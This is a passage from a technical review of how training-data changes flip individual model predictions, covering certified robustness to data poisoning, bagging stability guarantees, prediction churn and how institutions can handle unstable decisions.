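A more general approach is to track, at each training step, every parameter value that an attacker could have produced. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) start from the known initial parameters. At each step, they calculate the lowest and highest possible value of each parameter, given any permitted change to the current batch and any parameter values that earlier changes could have produced. The trained model's parameters must lie inside the box formed by the final ranges. If every model in the box gives the test case the same class, no permitted change can flip the prediction.

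This works for networks trained in the usual way, without a vote. But if the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the developer has to limit the size of each example's gradient during training, because otherwise a single example could move the parameters by any amount.

The box usually contains many models that no attack could produce. For each parameter, the calculation uses the altered examples that would move that parameter furthest, but a real attacker has to use the same altered examples for all the parameters. The box then gets wider at every step, because the range of gradients has to cover every model already inside it.

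Meyer and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried a box as a faster alternative to their exact method. In one comparison with 2% of labels in doubt, 80% of the predictions were safe, but the box could not prove this for any of them. With 1% in doubt, it could still certify 90% of the predictions for the digits 1 and 7.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the box by putting the altered data, every training step and the final predictions into one optimisation problem. Each altered dataset that the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also proves bounds on what any attack can achieve, which serve as certificates, and the answer is exact when the strongest attack found reaches the bound.

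So far this is practical only for very small problems. In a test with a linear model and 100 training points, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour for up to five relabelled points. For more than five, its certificate was still valid but not exact. The older bounding methods certified an accuracy of 0% on every dataset in these experiments, so their failure is weak evidence of how fragile the models were.

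Both methods fix the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so their certificates cover changes to the data in one particular training run. A new seed could still flip the prediction.

### Neighbours, trees and added noise

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are easy to certify if the measure of distance is fixed. Adding, removing or relabelling one example changes at most one of the *k* nearest neighbours. A vote of 36 to 14 among 50 neighbours therefore has a certified size of at least 10, as in partition voting. Here, even replacing one example with another counts as one change, because it changes at most one of the 50 neighbours.

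Proofs are harder for decision trees, because a single change to the training data can replace a split and everything below it. A proof has to cover every tree the altered data could produce. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni presented a method for such proofs in 2020, but Meyer and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical even for these simple models.

Another approach is to add noise, which limits the effect of any single example. In *randomised smoothing* over labels, which Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2020, many models are trained, and each label has a fixed probability of being reversed before each training run. The prediction is the class that most of the models choose. If the probability of reversal is 0.4, an example labelled "positive" stays positive with probability 0.6, and one labelled "negative" becomes positive with probability 0.4. Relabelling one example can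 therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Suppose 1% of the models predict the minority class, and each relabelled example can multiply that share by at most 1.5. Nine relabelled examples can then raise it to at most 1.5<sup>9</sup> × 1%, or about 38%, so the majority stays the same. With ten, the limit is 58%, so this simple argument guarantees the prediction against only nine. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the result of the vote without training all the models. Levine and Feizi report that this method's median certified size was 175 relabelled examples on CIFAR-10 and below 200 on MNIST, where accuracy was under 60%.

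Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee for any change to an example, including its input. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *A* and *B* that differ in one example and any set of outcomes *S*,

P(*M*(*A*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> P(*M*(*B*) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

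Let *S* be the set of models that give a certain test case the minority class, and let *δ* be zero. If training produces a model in *S* with probability 1%, then after *r* changes that probability is at most e<sup>*rε*</sup> × 1%. The most probable class cannot flip while this bound is below 50%, so it is guaranteed to survive 39 changes if *ε* is 0.1, three if *ε* is 1, and none if *ε* is 4.

The guarantee applies to the most probable class over many training runs. A developer who trains one private model may still get the other class, even if the data is unchanged. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues note that attacks in tests of private models have had less effect than the guarantee allows, so the true flip-set sizes may be larger than the certified ones.

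### The gap between certified and found sizes

Researchers have both certified predictions on CIFAR-10 and searched for training-data changes that flip them, though rarely with the same classifier. In the table, "certified" is the median certified size, and "found" is the number of changes a search needed for half of the test images.

| Classifier | Change | Certified | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all the data (Ilyas and colleagues) | Removal | None | About 200 to 250 |
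| One network trained on all the data (Ilyas and colleagues) | Relabelling | None | 35 |
| Vote of 50 networks (Levine and Feizi) | Addition or removal | 9 | Not reported |
| Vote of 1,000 small classifiers on shared features (Levine and Feizi) | Relabelling | 392 | Not reported |
| Vote of 10 infinitely wide networks (Mohgaonkar and colleagues) | Relabelling | 219 | About 220 |

For relabelling, the largest certified change is more than ten times the size of the change that Ilyas and colleagues found could flip predictions. The two results are compatible because a certificate applies only to the classifier it was proved for. The vote of 1,000 classifiers is harder to flip by relabelling than an ordinary network, probably because the shared features don't depend on the labels.

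The results for handwritten 1s and 7s differ even more. Meyer and colleagues' exact method shows that relabelling 2% to 3% of the training set is enough to flip a linear model's prediction for half of the test images. Levine and Feizi used a specialised version of their vote to certify every correctly classified image against 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007 training labels, or 46%. The vote was right on 95.5% of the test images, so this robustness did not greatly reduce accuracy.

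On CIFAR-10, the nine certified additions or removals are far fewer than the 200 or more removals that the search needed. The gap comes partly from the different classifiers and partly from the different kinds of change. The certificate covers any images an attacker might add, including wrongly labelled copies of the test case, while the search only removed images. The certificate also allows for a single change overturning a whole network, which may rarely be possible.

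Searches give only an upper bound on the number of removals needed to flip a prediction, since a better search might find a smaller set. The upper and lower bounds meet only for models that are linear, infinitely wide or trained on very few examples. None of these methods gives a useful certificate for an ordinary deep network trained on all of CIFAR-10. For half of the test images, we therefore know only that the number of removals needed to flip such a network's prediction is between one and about 200.

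## What can be done about a prediction that flips easily?

A developer can make predictions steadier by regularising the model more strongly, collecting more data or averaging many models. None of these prevents every flip near the decision threshold, so an institution also has to decide how to treat people whose predictions still flip easily.

### Stronger regularisation and more data

Stronger regularisation reduces how much each training example can change the model, but the model may also miss real patterns. In a decision tree, regularisation means limiting how far the tree can grow. For example, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, used 6,115 records to train models that assigned one of five causes of death based on interviews with the dead person's relatives. An ordinary decision tree was right 56.8%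 of the time, and removing one random training record changed only 0.2% of its predictions on average. A heavily regularised tree changed almost none, but it was right only 41.4% of the time, about 15 percentage points less than the ordinary tree.

More data usually makes predictions steadier without this loss of accuracy. In the simulation in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, training the two-layer network on ten times as many patients cut its flip rate near the threshold by more than half. Accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 74.1%, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would see little reason to collect the extra data. More data may not help someone with a rare condition unless it includes similar patients.

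### Averaging over resampled training sets

*Subbagging*, a variant of bagging, trains many models on random subsamples drawn without repeats and averages their scores. Each subsample is often half of the data. A given example is then missing from the training data of about half the models, which limits how far removing it can shift the average.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let *N* be the number of training examples, and let *p* be the chance that a given example is in a given subsample. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then for any test case, at most a fraction *δ* of the single removals can shift the average score by more than *ε*, provided that

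*δε*² ≥ (1 / (4(*N* − 1))) · *p* / (1 − *p*)

This guarantee holds for any learning algorithm and any training data, even if an opponent chooses the test case. Soloff and colleagues also constructed a learning algorithm whose bagged version comes close to the limit, so a much stronger guarantee would need assumptions about the algorithm.

When each subsample contains half of the data, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, and at most about 1/(4*ε*²) examples can each shift the score by more than *ε*. The limit is about 100 examples for a shift of 0.05, 25 for 0.1 and six for 0.2, regardless of the training set's size.

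Setting *ε* equal to the margin gives a limit on how many training examples can each flip the prediction when removed alone. If the average score is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the limit is six. If the score is 0.51, the limit is 2,500, which guarantees nothing for a training set of 1,000. Bagging limits how far the score moves, but a tiny movement can still change the class when the score is near the threshold.

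The guarantee also allows a few examples to have a large effect. Soloff and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that scores a test input 1 if it appears in the training data and 0 otherwise. If the input appears there once, half of the subsamples contain it, so the average score is 0.5. Removing that example reduces the average to 0.

By the same arithmetic, bagging can harm rare cases. If a network needs one particular training photograph to recognise a bird from below, half-size subsamples give that photograph to only half of the networks, so the vote is at best a tie. Bootstrap draws include the photograph more often, which leaves a narrow majority. Smaller subsamples strengthen the guarantee but make this problem worse. If each subsample contains a tenth of the data, at most two examples can shift a score by more than 0.1, but only one network in ten is trained on the photograph.

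The formula covers the removal of one example, and *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result to several. However, bagging does little to reduce the influence of a group of examples that all support the same prediction. If any one of ten similar examples is enough to support it, only about one in a thousand subsamples of half the training data contains none of them.

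The guarantee also assumes an unlimited number of subsamples. With a finite number, the average varies by chance. For about 1,000 training examples, Soloff and colleagues' formula requires almost 3,000 models to guarantee that at most 20% of single removals shift a score by more than 0.1. Training that many is feasible for logistic regression but usually not for a large neural network.

### How much averaging reduces disagreement

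When an organisation replaces a model with a retrained version, some predictions change even if accuracy stays the same. Engineers call this *prediction churn*. Edelhertz and colleagues measured it by removing one random training record at a time, retraining, and comparing the new predictions with the original model's. In the table, results before the arrow are for single models, and results after it are for averages of 500 models, each trained on half of the data. The last column gives the share of retrained models that disagreed with the original about the least steady test case.

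| Model | Accuracy | Average share of predictions that changed | Disagreement on the least steady case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 58.1% → 59.0% | 15.5% → 1.1% | 98.6% → 90.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 54.2% → 56.8% | 15.9% → 0.3% | 100% → 82.6% |
| Logistic regression | 59.3% → 60.4% | 0.1% → 0.5% | 21.0% → 72.0% |
| Decision tree | 56.8% → 54.7% | 0.2% → 1.3% | 15.8% → 91.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.5% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 1.9% | 28.4% → 97.6% |

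Averaging greatly reduced churn for the neural network and the boosted trees. Part of the original churn may have been seed variation, which averaging also reduces. Averaging increased churn for the three already steady models, especially for the least steady case.

Edelhertz and colleagues traced this to the random choice of subsamples. When they drew new subsamples without removing any data, predictions from a simple probabilistic classifier changed almost as often. If the scores of individual models vary by 0.2, the average of 500 still varies by about 0.009, enough to flip a case with a margin of 0.002. Using 2,500 models reduces the variation only to 0.004. Partition voting avoids this noise because a fixed rule decides which examples each model is trained on.

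Averaging can still help a model that is steady under single removals if the next training set will be very different. When Edelhertz and colleagues drew whole bootstrap samples, averaging reduced the decision tree's churn from 31.7% to 12.5%. When they removed 1,000 of 7,844 training records at a time from home-equity credit data, averaging reduced the churn of another kind of tree from 4.1% to 0.5%. Accuracy hardly changed. Averaging made almost no difference to linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, under these larger changes.

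Another approach is to combine thousands of decision trees that fit the full training set almost equally well. Removing data changes which trees fit well enough to be included, but not the trees themselves. On the credit data, this reduced churn as much as subbagging did. It works only if the trees make different predictions, and listing all the good models is practical for few types of model besides small trees.

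A developer can also train the new model partly to imitate the old one. This keeps decisions consistent over time, but it may preserve the old model's errors. The old model also remains just as dependent on a few training examples, so a prediction that stays the same after such training was not necessarily well supported.

### Giving more than one answer

Averaging cannot prevent flips near the threshold, so *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) combines it with a rule that can return several classes. With two classes, the rule returns both when the score is within a chosen distance of the threshold.

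If the threshold is 0.5 and any score within 0.1 of it gets both labels, a score of 0.61 gives "positive", 0.55 gives "positive or negative", and 0.39 gives "negative". A change in the data then has to shift the score by at least 0.2 to turn a clear "positive" into a clear "negative". When each subsample contains half the training data, there are at most six training examples whose removal, one at a time, could do this, however close the original score is to the threshold.

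In Edelhertz and colleagues' experiment, adding this rule to the averaged neural network reduced disagreement on the least steady case from 90.8% to 2.2%. The network gave more than one cause of death for at most 6.4% of test cases, and the share with a single, correct answer fell from 59.0% to 57.0%. Without averaging, the rule helped much less.

However, the 2.2% does not count a change from "cancer" to "cancer or heart disease", because the two answers are compatible. Edelhertz and colleagues found a much smaller benefit under a stricter measure that counts such changes. The stricter measure may suit decisions about people better, since an applicant whose answer changes from "approve" to "approve or refuse" no longer has a decision.

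### Contesting a decision through its training data

The law sometimes gives people a right to challenge a decision that the institution considers settled. Yang and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from a flip set, the few training examples whose removal would change the decision. The person could argue that those examples are mislabelled or irrelevant. The student who wrote about the brave cyclist could reasonably say that an essay on the mood of a memoir has nothing to do with cycling or courage.

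A wrong label is a stronger reason to change the training data than an example's apparent irrelevance. A text classifier that counts words learns a word's weight from all the texts that contain it, whatever their subject, so many of the texts behind a correct prediction would look irrelevant to a human reader. The examples in a flip set may also be valid, as most were in the relabelling sets of Yang, Xu and Yu's loan experiment.

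The existence of a flip set also doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Yang and colleagues' film-review classifier based on word counts was right on 79% of the test reviews, and removing training examples flipped 78% of its predictions. Even if all the wrong predictions flipped, nearly three-quarters of the flips turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. These figures include large flip sets, so the share could be different for small ones. But a correct prediction about a rare case may well depend on a single good training example.

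A complaint about one flip set can still be valid when the prediction has several, because removing that set would still change the result. A more serious problem is that people looking for errors that hurt their case will ignore errors that helped them. In the example with eight borrowers, removing a second record undid the flip caused by removing the first. To be fair, reviewers would therefore have to correct every error they found, whichever way it pushed the prediction.

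Retraining after such a correction can also change the predictions for many other people, as removing one man from Black and Fredrikson's census data did. An institution may therefore prefer to reconsider the disputed case by hand and correct the data before the next scheduled retraining.

The person may not be allowed to see the training data, because they contain other people's medical or financial records or are a trade secret. The institution could search for the flip set itself and show an independent reviewer only those examples. The search is fast enough with logistic regression, but for a neural network the reviewer would need evidence from many retrainings.

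Yang and colleagues accept that people must judge whether the examples in a flip set are accurate and relevant. They also sympathise with the objection that perhaps no model should make decisions important enough to need this kind of challenge. They reply that a model's suitability is a matter of degree, and that a way to contest predictions can be useful even when less is at stake. This supports using flip sets to decide which cases deserve a second look. A small set of clearly mislabelled examples is a good reason to review a decision, but the review still has to consider the facts of the person's case.

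### What an institution can do

An institution can let the system abstain when retrained models disagree. The number of people left without a prediction depends on which changes in the training data the institution wants to guard against. Edelhertz and colleagues' averaged network rarely gave more than one answer for the same case, but they tested only the removal of single training examples. Cooper and colleagues used a stricter test, with bootstrap samples, that would have left almost half of the people in COMPAS without a prediction. Abstaining can also harm people, since a loan applicant can't borrow the money without a decision.

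Cases on which retrained models disagree can be referred to a person. This makes most sense if that person can obtain new information, for instance by interviewing the applicant or ordering another test. A reviewer who sees only the same file may be no more consistent than the models. Referral also misses cases that every model gets wrong in the same way.

Reporting the spread leaves the decision with the professional. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of "20% to 60%" instead of "40%" can judge whether the difference matters for the treatment. Producing that range may require retraining the model a hundred times or more. Miller and Blume point out that their measures describe the variation between retrained models and give no formal guarantee about the uncertainty of an individual prediction. The measures also leave out other sources of error, such as wrong labels or a change in the patient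 population.

Miller and Blume argue that when models are about equally accurate, the reliability of individual predictions should be a main criterion for choosing between them. In their simulation, this criterion favours logistic regression over neural networks. They add that a more flexible but less stable model may still be preferable if it is more accurate, particularly on difficult cases. A simple model can also be consistently wrong about the same people, even when its average accuracy equals that of a more flexible model. If the simpler model is as accurate for small groups as it is overall, choosing it seems the best first step, because fewer cases will then require abstention or referral.

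Clinical reporting guidance does not yet seem to require such checks routinely. Riley and Collins recommended bootstrap checks of individual predictions in 2023, but in 2026 Miller and Blume still described standard evaluation as relying on averages. They propose a checklist covering how widely a patient's predicted risk varies between retrainings, how often the classification flips, which groups are most affected, and which modelling choices cause the instability. They cite no guideline that requires it, so a hospital that wants these figures will probably have to ask the developer for them.
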